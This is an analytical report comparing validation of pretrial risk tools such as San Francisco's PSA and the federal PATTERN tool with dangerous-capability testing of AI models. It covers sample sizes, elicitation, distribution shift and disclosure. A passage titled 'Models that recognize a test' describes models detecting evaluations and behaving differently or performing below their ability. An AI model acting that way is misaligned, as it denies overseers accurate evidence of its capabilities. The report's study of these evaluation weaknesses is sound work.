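The San Francisco Pretrial Diversion Project, a nonprofit, supervised defendants in the city for decades. It also calculated their PSA scores. On May 28, the San Francisco Superior Court (2026) announced that it would move this work to the county's probation department. The court said the nonprofit had refused to hand over financial and other records and had sent judges inaccurate reports, some of which wrongly said people had broken their release conditions.

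The nonprofit's supporters pointed to its results. The sheriff's office, which held a contract with the nonprofit, said the nonprofit had a "safety rate" of 94 percent in 2025. The chief executive of San Francisco Superior Court put the figure at 69.5 percent in a June 9 letter, *Response to San Francisco Pretrials’ (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026).

Both figures may be right, because they are based on different definitions of failure. The sheriff counts a failure when a client is arraigned (formally brought to court) on a new charge or a probation or parole violation. The court counts one when police arrest a client again, and prosecutors drop many arrests before arraignment. Changing the definition raises the failure rate from 6 percent to 30.5 percent.

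The court's figure also has weaknesses, and the letter calls it preliminary. The court's computer system does not record when the nonprofit stopped supervising someone, so the court assumed that supervision lasted until the case ended. An arrest after supervision stopped would therefore count against the nonprofit. The court also counted cases, while the sheriff's office counted clients, so one arrest of a person with two open cases could count twice in the court's figure.

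The nonprofit's chief executive, David Mauroff, told Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, that the difference was methodological and that the nonprofit followed its field's standard. He argued that an arrest does not establish an offense when people are presumed innocent. Another executive said the nonprofit had responded to every data request from the court. In its letter, the court also called the nonprofit "responsive" but said it had still not received the client records it requested in April.

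Mauroff has a good point about arrests, which partly reflect where police patrol and whom they stop. But according to the court's letter, the nonprofit had compared San Francisco's safety rate of 96 percent, which was based on arraignments, with rates of 61 to 73 percent in the state's pilot program, which were based on arrests. Measured by arrests, San Francisco was within the pilot's range. The PSA also predicts arrests, so a county that checked its new-arrest scores against the arraignment figure would conclude that the tool greatly overestimated risk.

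The figures did not cause the court's decision, which it had announced twelve days before it published them. On June 2, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2026) had authorized a new three-year contract between the sheriff and the nonprofit, but this did not save the program. Solinsky Duryea (2026) reported in *S.F.’s trailblazing pretrial program is closing. Its replacement isn’t ready* that by September 23 the nonprofit was winding down and had mostly stopped taking clients, and no replacement was ready.

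### How much can 22 checks show?

The San Francisco Superior Court also objected to how the sheriff's office had checked the nonprofit's PSA scores. Staff had reviewed 22 of the 8,134 assessments from 2025 and found them "98 percent accurate", well above the goal of 85 percent. (Since 98 percent of 22 is not a whole number, they probably counted individual entries on the forms.)

Even if the auditors had found no errors in the 22 assessments they checked, the true error rate could still have been as high as about 13 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With a 5 percent error rate, the chance that all 22 would be correct is 0.95^22, or 32 percent. With a 13 percent error rate, the chance is just under 5 percent, the conventional statistical cutoff. Across 8,134 assessments, a 13 percent error rate would mean more than 1,000 mistakes.

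The same calculation works for any number of checks.

| Checks, all without an error | Highest error rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 22 | 13% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For anything above about 20 checks, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives nearly the same answer.

The court's letter gave a margin of error of 20 to 21 percentage points, which is too high. The formula behind that figure assumes that about half the assessments are wrong. If nearly all are right, the margin is smaller, though 22 checks are still weak evidence. Both calculations also require that staff picked the 22 at random. If they chose the tidiest files, even 300 checks with no errors would be little evidence that the other assessments were right.

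### What AI evaluators get to see

Evaluators of AI models face the same difficulties with access and sample size. They also have to consider that a model might do better if they tried harder to draw out its abilities.

METR's April 2025 report on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini is typical. METR had about three weeks to test the models before release and used simple scaffolds. It warned that more elicitation effort would probably have raised the scores. As with New Mexico's jail logs, the evaluator disclosed what it lacked, but readers could not tell how much higher the scores would have been.

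Access also affects how an evaluator interprets a failure. If METR can read a model's written reasoning, it can see whether the model misunderstood the task, ran out of time or chose not to try. If METR has only the final answer, all of these look like inability. METR did see the model's reasoning for its GPT-5 report later that year, on the terms described earlier.

An evaluator with good access to a model can still test it too little. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, tested models on simulated computer networks and varied how many tokens, or chunks of text, a model could use in each attempt. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million improved the same model's performance by up to 59 percent. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have greatly underestimated what a criminal could do by letting the model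 run longer.

OpenAI went further in August 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold. This is much better evidence than a low score from the ordinary model, because the testers did what a determined attacker would do, but it depends on the testers having been at least as skilled as the attacker.

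Pretrial tools have no equivalent of elicitation. Reed's points come from court records, so more skillful questioning would not raise the score.

### Zero successes in ten attempts

The arithmetic for San Francisco's 22 assessments also applies to a model that fails a dangerous task every time. If a model tries ten times to break into a test network and never succeeds, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent. After only three failed attempts, it could be as high as 63 percent.

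Attackers can also try again. Suppose the true success rate is 10 percent. Testers who make ten attempts have a 35 percent chance of seeing no success and reporting that the model can't do it. An attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out a success rate above 1 percent, testers would need about 300 failures in a row, which is expensive when each attempt uses 100 million tokens.

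In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong cyber abilities. The model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If the institute had made only three of those ten attempts, chosen at random, it would have had a 29 percent chance of seeing no success.

More attempts at one task reduce only some of the uncertainty. San Francisco's staff could in principle have drawn their sample at random from a complete list of 8,134 assessments. No one has a list of all the attacks a model might help with, so testers choose tasks by judgment. Three hundred failures at one simulated break-in show that the model can't do that break-in under those conditions, but not whether it could do a different one. Tests can also overstate a model's ability. The institute noted that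 its test network had no active defenders, so success there did not prove that the model could break into a well-protected company.

Companies can respond to this uncertainty by treating an unclear result as a bad one. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections against misuse in making weapons. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold for them, but it could no longer rule that out. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it paused some work on Astra. New Mexico's researchers also lacked much of the evidence they needed, but they recommended no change. Leaving the tool in use, like leaving the protections off, puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects a problem. Anthropic and OpenAI took on that burden themselves, at least in these cases.

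### Results without methods

Readers can do this arithmetic only if the developer publishes the number of attempts. A reader who sees "0 percent" in a system card needs to know whether the model failed 3 attempts or 300, how many tokens it could use, which scaffold it had, and whether the tested version refused dangerous requests.

Developers have often published less than that. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a brief first model card about three weeks later. That summer, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that only three of the seven companies it graded reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

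The summary that SB 53 requires may not help, since a company could satisfy the law with a sentence reporting that the model stayed below its threshold. SB 36 is stricter on this point because counties must publish the whole study, so anyone can look for the 22 cases or the missing districts in a pretrial study and recalculate if they find them.

There is good reason to keep some details private, because a published list of biological test questions could help someone make a weapon, and future models might learn the answers from it. Publishing attempt counts, token limits and the version tested would add very little to either risk.

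### Models that nobody released

AI evaluations also have a selective labels problem. If a company withholds a model because it scored badly, nobody learns whether the score was right.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software, but did not release it to the public. That may well have been the right choice, but it means there is no record of what criminals would have done with the model. When a company releases a model with safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra, the record covers only what people did with the safeguards in place. Few incidents could mean either that the safeguards worked or that the model was less dangerous than its score suggested.

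Courts record every missed hearing, but records of AI misuse are incomplete even for released models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. Anthropic could see this because the attackers were using its computers. If they had downloaded an open model and run it on their own computers, no developer would have had a log to check.

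The statistical remedies transfer poorly to dangerous-capability evaluations. Imputation would mean using the record of weaker, released models to predict what a withheld model would have done, but a model is usually withheld because it can do things the released ones couldn't. Contraction requires many judges who are randomly assigned similar cases, whereas a handful of companies each decide about their own models.

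Something like contraction might still be possible when companies differ in how cautious they are. If one company withholds a model and another releases one with similar scores, what people do with the released model is evidence about the withheld one. The scores would be comparable only if both companies used the same tests, put similar effort into elicitation, and published enough for an outsider to confirm this. Someone would also have to collect reports of misuse from the companies and the victims.

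## Do results still hold when the cases or the system change?

Even a validation with complete records describes only the people and courts it covered, but officials rely on it for later defendants and sometimes for those in another county. Statisticians call it distribution shift when the cases people use a test on differ from the cases researchers used to build or check it.

### Four kinds of change

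Four things can change after a validation: which people staff assess, how often those people fail, what counts as a failure, and how the court system around the tool works. The table applies each change to County A, which had 100 people at each score.

| What changes in County A | Failure rate, low score | Failure rate, high score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 30% | 0.66 |
| Police stop booking people for minor offenses, so staff assess only 50 people with low scores | 10% | 30% | 0.62 |
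| The bus route to the courthouse closes, and everyone fails twice as often | 20% | 60% | 0.71 |
| The court stops counting a missed hearing if the person comes in within a week | 5% | 15% | 0.64 |
| The court sends text reminders, which mostly help people with high scores | 10% | 15% | 0.56 |

The AUC does not reliably show which of these changes matter. It is highest after the bus route closes, when a release matrix based on the old rates would be most wrong. It is lowest after the court starts sending reminders, even though fewer people then miss court. When police stop booking people for minor offenses, the AUC falls, but the matrix needs no revision because each score still corresponds to the same risk.

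In real counties several of these changes usually happen at once, and researchers have to work out afterward which one moved the numbers.

### San Francisco before and after adoption

San Francisco adopted the PSA in May 2016. Lowenkamp's earlier study covered 15,876 of the county's cases from 2010 to 2013. Skog and Lacoe examined 9,881 cases from May 2016 to December 2019 in which the defendant left jail before the case ended.

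The AUCs changed only moderately. For missed hearings the figure rose from 0.61 to 0.63, for new arrests it fell from 0.69 to 0.62, and for new violent arrests it fell from 0.68 to 0.66. (The 0.66 is for the underlying points. The yes-or-no violence flag, which is what a judge sees, had an AUC of only 0.57.)

The failure rates changed far more. The table shows the percentage of people at each score who failed, alongside the developer's national figures.

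| Score | Missed hearing, national | Missed hearing, SF 2010–13 | Missed hearing, SF 2016–19 | New arrest, national | New arrest, SF 2010–13 | New arrest, SF 2016–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16 | 34 | 10 | 7 | 33 |
| 2 | 15 | 27 | 44 | 15 | 14 | 49 |
| 3 | 20 | 34 | 51 | 23 | 21 | 55 |
| 4 | 31 | 39 | 60 | 30 | 27 | 62 |
| 5 | 35 | 44 | 69 | 48 | 31 | 68 |
| 6 | 40 | 40 | 66 | 55 | 37 | 74 |

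In the later cases, police rearrested people with the lowest score about as often as they had those with a 5 or 6 in the earlier cases. A judge who saw Reed's 4 and 5 and relied on the national figures would expect a 31 percent chance of a missed hearing and a 48 percent chance of a new arrest. The later San Francisco figures for those scores are 60 and 68 percent.

The difference was largest for violence. Among people with the violence flag, 94 percent avoided a new violent arrest in the earlier study and 64 percent in the later one. Among people without the flag, that share fell from 98 to 84 percent.

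### How much could definitions explain?

The rate of new violent arrests rose from 6 to 36 percent among flagged people and from 2 to 16 percent among the rest. San Francisco's defendants are very unlikely to have become six to eight times as violent in a few years. The two studies also measured things differently, and simple arithmetic shows how much each difference could matter.

In the later study, 12 percent of people were flagged, compared with 4 percent in the earlier one. This difference explains very little of the rise in new violent arrests, from about 2 percent of cases to 18 percent. If only 4 percent of people in the later study had been flagged, and the arrest rates among flagged and unflagged people had stayed the same, the overall rate would still have been about 17 percent.

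Lowenkamp also calculated scores from San Francisco's own records, which left out convictions and missed hearings elsewhere. Skog and Lacoe suggest that the resulting underestimates of risk may explain some of the gap, but the underestimates should have had the opposite effect. Someone Lowenkamp scored as a 2 might have been a 4 with a full record, so the low-score groups in the earlier study were probably riskier than they looked. With more complete scoring, Skog and Lacoe should have found fewer failures at each score, but they found more.

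A more promising explanation is that Lowenkamp counted new arrests only in San Francisco, while Skog and Lacoe counted them anywhere in California. San Francisco is small and has large neighbors, so the earlier study could have missed many arrests. But to explain the whole gap among flagged people, five out of six of their new violent arrests would have had to happen outside the county, which seems too many.

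The list of violent offenses may also have differed. The PSA's list for California is broad and includes misdemeanor battery, which the state's penal code does not class as violent. It is unclear which list Lowenkamp used. A narrower list would have reduced the earlier count of violent arrests, but it could not explain why the rate of new arrests of any kind rose from 7 to 33 percent among people with the lowest score.

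In Sonoma County, the results depended on how failure was defined. The Judicial Council of California applied three definitions to the same 1,761 releases there. The failure rate was 47.5 percent when any arrest counted, 17.4 percent when only arrests that led to filed charges counted, and 12.8 percent when only arrests that led to convictions counted. The AUC was 0.73 for the first definition and 0.66 for the other two.

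If the earlier San Francisco study had effectively counted only filed charges, applying Sonoma's ratio of charges to arrests would reduce the later study's 36 percent to about 13 percent and its 16 percent to about 6 percent. That would close roughly three-quarters of both gaps, but new violent arrests would still be two to three times as common as in the earlier study. This adjustment is also generous, because Skog and Lacoe describe the earlier study as counting arrests, and Sonoma's incomplete charge records exaggerate the drop from arrests to charges.

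The increase in missed hearings is better evidence that something besides the definition of an arrest changed. Missed hearings roughly doubled among people with the lowest score, and they don't depend on where police make arrests or which offenses count as violent. Skog and Lacoe counted every warrant for a missed hearing, including those a judge later recalled, but got similar results when they left the recalled ones out.

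Differences in definitions could therefore explain much of the gap in arrests, but probably not all of it. Judges may have released riskier people at each score after 2016, because San Francisco adopted the PSA partly to release more people without bail. We can't tell from the two studies how much that contributed.

City officials were already citing conflicting figures in 2021. ABC7 News reported in *55% of alleged criminals released in San Francisco reoffended before trial* that the sheriff's office had told a city committee that fewer than 10 percent of the most violent defendants, and roughly 20 percent or less of the others, had committed new crimes before trial. The 55 percent in the headline is Skog and Lacoe's rate of new arrests for nearly the same years. It is almost three times the sheriff's 20 percent, a ratio similar to that between arrests and filed charges in Sonoma. If the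 office was already counting arraignments, as it did for 2025, its definition of a new crime could by itself explain most of the disagreement.

### Differences by race and sex

In San Francisco, Black and White defendants with the same score also attended hearings at different rates. Among defendants with a missed-hearing score of 4, 49 percent of Black defendants made all their hearings, compared with 32 percent of White defendants. Black defendants also had the higher rate at scores of 2 and 3, by 5 and 8 percentage points respectively. The score therefore overstated Black defendants' risk relative to White defendants'.

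Skog and Lacoe found no significant difference in new arrests between Black and White defendants with the same score, but they did find one between men and women. Police rearrested men more often, by 7 percentage points at a score of 2, 6 percentage points at a score of 3 and 17 percentage points at a score of 6.

The violence flag is harder to interpret. Skog and Lacoe write that flagged Black defendants were more likely than flagged White defendants to avoid a new violent arrest, but in their figures 64 percent of both groups avoided one. Among defendants without the flag, 80 percent of Black defendants and 87 percent of White defendants did. The absence of a flag was therefore a less reliable sign that a Black defendant would avoid violence, at least if arrests are a fair measure of violence.

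Nobody knows whether these differences were new, because the earlier study did not test for them.

### Bernalillo County's extra hearings

Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which includes Albuquerque, began using the PSA in June 2017, for felony cases only. *Bernalillo County Public Safety Assessment Validation Study, Report in Brief* (Ferguson, De La Cerda and colleagues, 2021) examined 10,289 cases that closed by March 2020. It found AUCs of 0.64 for both missed hearings and new charges and 0.57 for new violent charges, and recommended repeating the study every two years.

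Three years later, *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) repeated the validation with 22,387 cases from July 2017 to June 2023 and found almost the same AUCs. But the share of people who missed a hearing rose from 19.7 percent before the pandemic to 29.7 percent during it and 33.5 percent afterward.

Severson and Ferguson think the main cause was a March 2022 rule from the state's Supreme Court that made status hearings mandatory for defendants who were not in jail. The researchers counted 21 such hearings from 2017 to 2021 and 2,492 in 2022 and 2023. More hearings mean more chances to miss one. Someone with a 5 percent chance of missing any given hearing has about a 10 percent chance of missing at least one if there are two hearings and 26 percent if there are six, although the person is no less reliable.

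The rule can't explain the whole rise in missed hearings. The share of people who missed a hearing rose from 7 percent in the year to June 2018 to 23 percent in the following year, before the pandemic or the new rule. The average case also became about twice as long between those years, but the median barely changed, so longer cases are only a partial explanation. The later jump, from 26 percent in the year to June 2022 to 36 percent in the year after, fits the rule better.

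The 33.5 percent figure is also weak. It comes from 827 cases that opened after May 5, 2023, and closed before the study ended on June 30, so it covers only very short cases. The researchers also say in one place that they excluded cases still open on March 31, 2023, which would have left none in this group.

The tool's performance could also have declined moderately after 2020 without visibly changing the AUCs. Nearly half of the cases in the second study date from before the pandemic, and most of those were probably in the first study too. Severson and Ferguson did not publish separate AUCs for the later cases. If the tool had stopped working altogether after 2020, the combined AUC would have dropped noticeably.

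They did find two weaknesses that had also appeared in 2021. The violence flag was little better than chance for Black defendants, with an AUC of 0.53. Being 22 or younger, which adds two points to a new-arrest score, had no clear relationship with new charges. In San Francisco, by contrast, young defendants had more new arrests than older defendants with similar records.

San Francisco's racial gap in missed hearings did not appear in Bernalillo, where people of different races with the same score missed court at similar rates. A county that relies on a neighbor's study, as SB 36 allows, could therefore wrongly conclude that its own tool is biased or unbiased.

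The overall rates in the two counties differ widely, but this may be mostly because the counties counted different things. Bernalillo counted new charges in its own courts, while San Francisco counted new arrests. In Bernalillo, 8 percent of people with the lowest new-arrest score and 30 percent of those with the highest had a new charge. In San Francisco, 33 and 74 percent had a new arrest, so even its lowest-risk group had a higher rate than Bernalillo's highest-risk group. If Sonoma's ratio of arrests to charges held in San Francisco, San Francisco's figures would fall to about 12 and 27 percent, close to Bernalillo's.

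### The pandemic

The pandemic changed who was in California's samples. In April 2020 the Judicial Council set bail at zero for most misdemeanors and lower-level felonies. Police and jails then released many people without the risk assessment they would normally have had. Arrest patterns probably changed as well.

Courts also took longer to finish cases. The samples include only finished cases, so they had too many short ones, in which people had less time to fail. Sonoma's study covers July 2020 to January 2022, and only 1,761 of its 5,240 assessments were usable. The council warned that its sample was "very likely different" from what it would have been without the pandemic, and Sacramento County Probation published the same warning in its 2022 study.

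During the pandemic, missed hearings rose in Bernalillo, while the appearance rate among clients of San Francisco's pretrial nonprofit increased from 69 to 76 percent. San Francisco had moved hearings online, and Skog and Lacoe add that judges may have excused more absences. Neither county could have used the other's results to predict how the pandemic would change its own failure rates.

SB 36 makes no exception for unusual years, so a county that validated its tool on pandemic cases met the deadline and could wait three years before checking whether the results still held.

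### Do bail reforms make old data misleading?

Counties often adopt a risk tool as part of a larger reform meant to reduce failures. Koepke and Robinson argue in *Danger Ahead*, a 2018 draft article, that this creates a contradiction, because the tool is based on data from the old system and its forecasts don't reflect the reform. They call these forecasts "zombie predictions" and expect them to overstate risk.

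The argument depends on reforms working, and some evidence suggests they do. In a New York City experiment, text reminders reduced missed hearings by 21 percent, or 26 percent when the message gave more information. In the PSA's national figures, someone with a score of 4 has a 31 percent chance of missing a hearing. If a county's reminders reduced that chance by 26 percent, it would fall to 23 percent, and a matrix written for the old rate would be too strict.

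Money bail could have a similar effect on arrests. In Harris County, Texas, researchers estimated that even short stays in jail made people more likely to be arrested later. If a county stops jailing people who can't afford bail, its defendants may become less likely to be arrested than those in the tool's historical data.

Koepke and Robinson also worry that the error could reinforce itself. A county that overestimates risk may impose stricter conditions than people need. Some studies have found that strict conditions make low-risk defendants more likely to fail. Officials could then take those failures as proof that the tool was right.

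The developers of Colorado's pretrial risk tool expected 49 percent of people in the highest-risk category to miss court. The actual rate was 20 percent in Denver in 2013, 23 percent there in 2014, and 15 percent in Mesa County in 2014.

The reform may not have caused those large gaps. The developers expected 8 percent of defendants to fall in the top category, but Denver put 22 percent there in 2012, before the state passed its reform. A category nearly three times as large as expected probably includes many less risky defendants. High-risk defendants may also have come to court more often because Denver supervised them more closely.

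San Francisco contradicts the claim that old data overstate risk, because its failure rates were much higher than the national figures. Bernalillo fits the claim better for new charges, where 30 percent of people with the highest score failed instead of 55 percent, though its narrower definition may also explain the lower rate. These results support Koepke and Robinson's point that old rates can mislead, but officials should not assume they know in which direction.

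Reforms can also change who is released. The California Policy Lab reported in 2024 that pretrial release and intensive supervision both increased in San Francisco after the Humphrey ruling, which required judges to consider whether a defendant could afford bail. Releasing more people could raise the failure rate and supervising them more closely could lower it, so evaluators would need new data to determine which effect is larger.

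Koepke and Robinson recommend using recent local data and continuously comparing predictions with outcomes. Skog and Lacoe more modestly suggest a new study about a year after any change to the scores or the local policy. Their approach would catch changes the county makes on purpose, but it would miss a change like Bernalillo's extra hearings, which came from another court.

### When a ranking is enough

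A tool can still be useful when its published rates are wrong, as long as it ranks people correctly. Suppose a county has 300 released defendants and enough staff to phone 100 of them before each hearing. It should phone the 100 with the highest scores, whether people who score 6 miss court 40 percent of the time or 66 percent.

Rankings seem to hold up better than rates. In San Francisco, the AUC for missed hearings was slightly higher after adoption, even though people at every score were missing court far more often. But for new arrests, Skog and Lacoe list AUCs for the PSA ranging from 0.62 in San Francisco to 0.72 in Los Angeles, a difference that would separate a fair tool from a strong one.

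Rates are also fairly easy to fix. A county can keep the PSA's points, replace the national rates in its matrix with its own, as Montana has, and reconsider which conditions to assign to each box. But until a county does this, a correct ranking does not justify jailing or closely supervising anyone.

The same defense helps AI developers less. A company could use a ranking to decide which of its models experts should examine first, but not to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

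### Models that change after testing

Suppose Larkfield's next model scores 35 percent on its biology test, below the company's threshold of 40. Three months after release, Larkfield trains the model further and lets it search scientific papers and run code. The model would now score 50 percent, but nobody will know unless someone repeats the test. The EU code would call for an updated report, and California would call for a new summary if the change were substantial.

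Suppose Larkfield adds a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions. Ordinary users can then get less help from the model, but a capability test that bypasses the filter would still give 50 percent. To learn what the filter achieves, testers have to test it too. Similarly, the PSA gives Reed a 4 for missed hearings whether or not the court sends reminders, so the score doesn't reflect any effect the reminders have.

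Anthropic sells the same underlying model as two products with different safeguards, according to its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is generally available. Mythos is for organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply for it.

A test of the underlying model's capabilities applies to both Fable and Mythos, but a test of Fable's safeguards applies only to Fable. If Anthropic loosened the rules on who may use Mythos, the old capability score would still be correct, but the decision based on it might not be. Similarly, Reed's scores lead to different levels in the Montana and New Orleans release matrices.

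### Tests that become too easy

A test also stops distinguishing between models when they all get the top score. OpenAI's Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. If OpenAI's next two models also score 100, the three will be tied, and the test's AUC will be 0.5 even if one of them is far more dangerous. A pretrial risk tool would have the same problem if it gave every defendant a 6.

Developers then have to write a harder test. This separates models that tied on the old test but changes what a score means. A model that gets 40 percent on the new test may be more capable than one that got 90 percent on the old test, so developers have to set the threshold again. Any evidence that the old scores predicted real harm no longer applies directly to the new ones.

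Testers can connect the two tests by running some of the same models on both. The Judicial Council did something similar in Sonoma when it applied three definitions of failure to the same releases. Without that overlap in models, nobody can tell whether a change in scores comes from the models or the test.

### Ten doublings in three years

Models improve much faster than the population of a county changes. METR measures this improvement by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR found that time horizons on its tasks, mostly software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours.

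At that pace, the interval between checks makes an enormous difference.

| Time between checks | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months, as for California's summaries on internal use | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 6 months, as in the EU code for the most capable models | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| 1 year, as in the First Step Act | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 3 years, as in SB 36 | 10 | 1,024 times |

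A thousandfold increase from 27 hours would be about 14 years of full-time work. This illustrates how quickly a check could go out of date and is not a forecast. Small differences in pace compound. Growth from 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months implies a doubling about every 4.2 months, which would be roughly a 380-fold increase in three years. METR also moved to harder tasks between the two measurements, so the 1-hour and 27-hour figures are not strictly comparable, and longer software tasks do not translate directly into more help with a weapon.

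Large gains in capability come between one model and its successors, which developers usually test at release. But the evidence that the test works goes out of date. If researchers showed in 2026 that a biology test predicted how much help a model gave, they would have shown it only for the models of 2026. By 2029, developers might be using the same test on models that solve problems in ways the researchers never saw.

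### Models that recognize a test

AI evaluations also face a kind of distribution shift that pretrial tools do not. Some models can detect that they are being tested, and they may behave differently when they do. A model might be more careful than it would be with a real user, or perform below its ability. Even an accurate record of its behavior in tests would then mislead testers about how it behaves elsewhere.

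Reed can't change a court record by realizing that someone is about to score it. A person who knows about the PSA might make more effort to attend hearings, but that would be a real improvement that benefits the court.

A more realistic test helps only if the model can't distinguish it from ordinary use, which is hard to establish from the test alone. Developers can compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary use, where they have permission to look. If the two differ, developers have reason to distrust the test, even before they know the cause. A match is reassuring mainly about common situations, because ordinary users rarely ask for the kind of help that dangerous-capability evaluations test for.

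## Did the findings change how the tools were used?

Audit findings changed PATTERN, which scores federal prisoners, more than any other tool described so far. San Francisco's audit led to a request for changes, but it is unclear whether any followed. Virginia is replacing its tool, apparently for reasons that have little to do with validation. Kentucky judges set aside the advice attached to a score so often that correcting the score could have had only a limited effect.

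### San Francisco's request for changes

In 2021 Skog and Lacoe judged that the PSA met the usual minimum for accuracy in San Francisco, but called the signs of bias "concerning". They advised the city's PSA working group to review the scales with Arnold Ventures and look for changes that would reduce the differences between groups. A county that adjusted the points by itself might make the whole tool invalid. They also suggested looking for low-cost ways to raise attendance, especially among women with high missed-hearing scores, who came to court less often than men with the same scores. They wanted studies both before and after any change to the scales or the city's framework.

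SF Pretrial, the nonprofit that then calculated the scores, asked Arnold Ventures to help it make changes in response to the findings. Skog and Lacoe mention the request but not what the changes were, and it is unclear whether anyone made them. The PSA's terms of use, at least in their 2022 version, barred SF Pretrial from changing the factors or points itself. The city kept using the PSA. When the court moved the scoring to the probation department in 2026, the court complained about withheld records and inaccurate reports, not bias in the tool.

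City officials could change their own framework without asking the developer, and had done so twice before the study. Their first version listed 12 groups of offenses that led to "Release Not Recommended" regardless of the person's scores. They added two more groups in September 2017 and five firearm charges in July 2019. A separate list of charges raised the recommended supervision by one level. Together these rules changed the recommendation for 26 percent of the people in the study whom judges released and 33 percent of those they detained, so better scores would have made less difference in those cases.

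Judges also departed from the framework in both directions. Of the people they held despite a recommendation for release, a quarter had been recommended for release without active supervision. In these cases the judge's decision differed most from the score, and a validation study can't show which was right because the people stayed in jail.

It would have been hard for the PSA to fail its audit outright. California Policy Lab's project page, *Evaluation and Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*, says a valid tool must predict at statistically significant rates that are also "acceptable to the PSA Workgroup", but gives no figure for an acceptable rate. With nearly 10,000 cases, even a weak tool would probably reach statistical significance, and the local officials who used the PSA would decide whether its rates were acceptable.

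### Correcting PATTERN

The first annual review of PATTERN, published in January 2021, was supposed to validate the tool. The consultants found the coding errors described earlier and postponed the validation until they were corrected. The National Institute of Justice reported that correcting the data changed 37 of the tool's 60 item weights.

The consultants then rescored everyone in federal prison on November 28, 2020. About 11 percent of men and 10 percent of women moved to a different risk category. The most important moves were between low and medium risk, which affected 5,130 men. The uncorrected tool had placed 2,793 of them too high and 2,337 too low.

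That line affects how soon a prisoner can leave. An eligible prisoner earns 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programs, and one in the minimum or low category can earn 15. Over 360 days of programs, a prisoner earns 120 days at the first rate and 180 at the second. A prisoner in the medium or high category generally needs a warden's exception to use the credits for an earlier transfer out of prison.

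According to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), the Bureau of Prisons first fixed the simplest mistakes, the misprinted points and cutoffs, and reassessed 1,745 people whose category had been wrong because of them. It left the faulty weights in place because the Justice Department wanted to consult the Independent Review Committee and others before replacing them, and the consultants had to rebuild the tool on a new dataset.

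The result was version 1.3, which the consultants recommended in December 2021. In April 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) announced that the Bureau would switch to it around May 7, about 16 months after the first review. The harm in the meantime was probably smaller than one would expect from the numbers, because the pandemic had disrupted the programs through which prisoners earn credits. But a prisoner whom the old weights had wrongly put at medium risk had to wait for a committee, a rebuilt dataset and the attorney general before the Bureau switched versions.

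The review also found errors in how staff scored prisoners. Staff had been filling in PATTERN forms by hand, and when Bureau researchers compared the recorded risk levels with those that their own software produced, more than 20 percent did not match. Mistakes were most common on complicated items, such as a prisoner's disciplinary reports and completed programs. PATTERN's AUCs could not have revealed this problem because they were based on scores that researchers had calculated from databases, not the scores that staff had recorded. The Bureau automated the scoring by the summer of 2021.

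Publication probably helped keep pressure on the Justice Department. WABE's *Justice Department works to curb racial bias in deciding who's released* says that NPR reported in early 2022 on "sloppy math mistakes" that had put thousands of prisoners in the wrong category. The department announced its changes a few months later, but its consultants had already recommended version 1.3 by then, so the press coverage was not the only cause.

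### The racial gap that remained

Version 1.3 of PATTERN did not fix the racial disparities that the consultants had found in older versions. The general recidivism tool predicts whether someone will have almost any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years. It overpredicted for Black, Hispanic and Asian people, who reoffended less often than White people with the same score. It underpredicted for Native Americans, and the separate tool for violent recidivism underpredicted for Black men.

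The gap was widest near the line between low and medium risk. Among women released in fiscal years 2014 and 2015 with a general score of 35, then the lowest score that counted as medium, about 54 percent of White women and about 44 percent of Black and Hispanic women reoffended.

Attorney General Merrick Garland responded by changing the cutoffs between risk categories on the general tool. The low category for women now goes up to 38 points, so a woman with 35 points qualifies for it. The U.S. Department of Justice estimated the effect for men as follows.

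| Men | In the minimum or low category before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White | 55.7% | 65.2% |
| Black | 31.7% | 43.1% |
| Hispanic | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Native American | 21.7% | 33.8% |
| Asian | 70.0% | 78.9% |

This changed how the government used the tool and helped prisoners of every group, but it did less to reduce the differences between groups. The gap between the shares of White and Black men in the lower categories fell from 24.0 percentage points to 22.1. White men had been 1.76 times as likely as Black men to be in one of those categories. The department's table lists the new ratio as 1.42, but the department's percentages give 1.51.

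Moving a cutoff also doesn't change what each score means. A Black woman with 39 points is now just above the cutoff, as one with 35 used to be, and is probably less likely to reoffend than a White woman with the same score.

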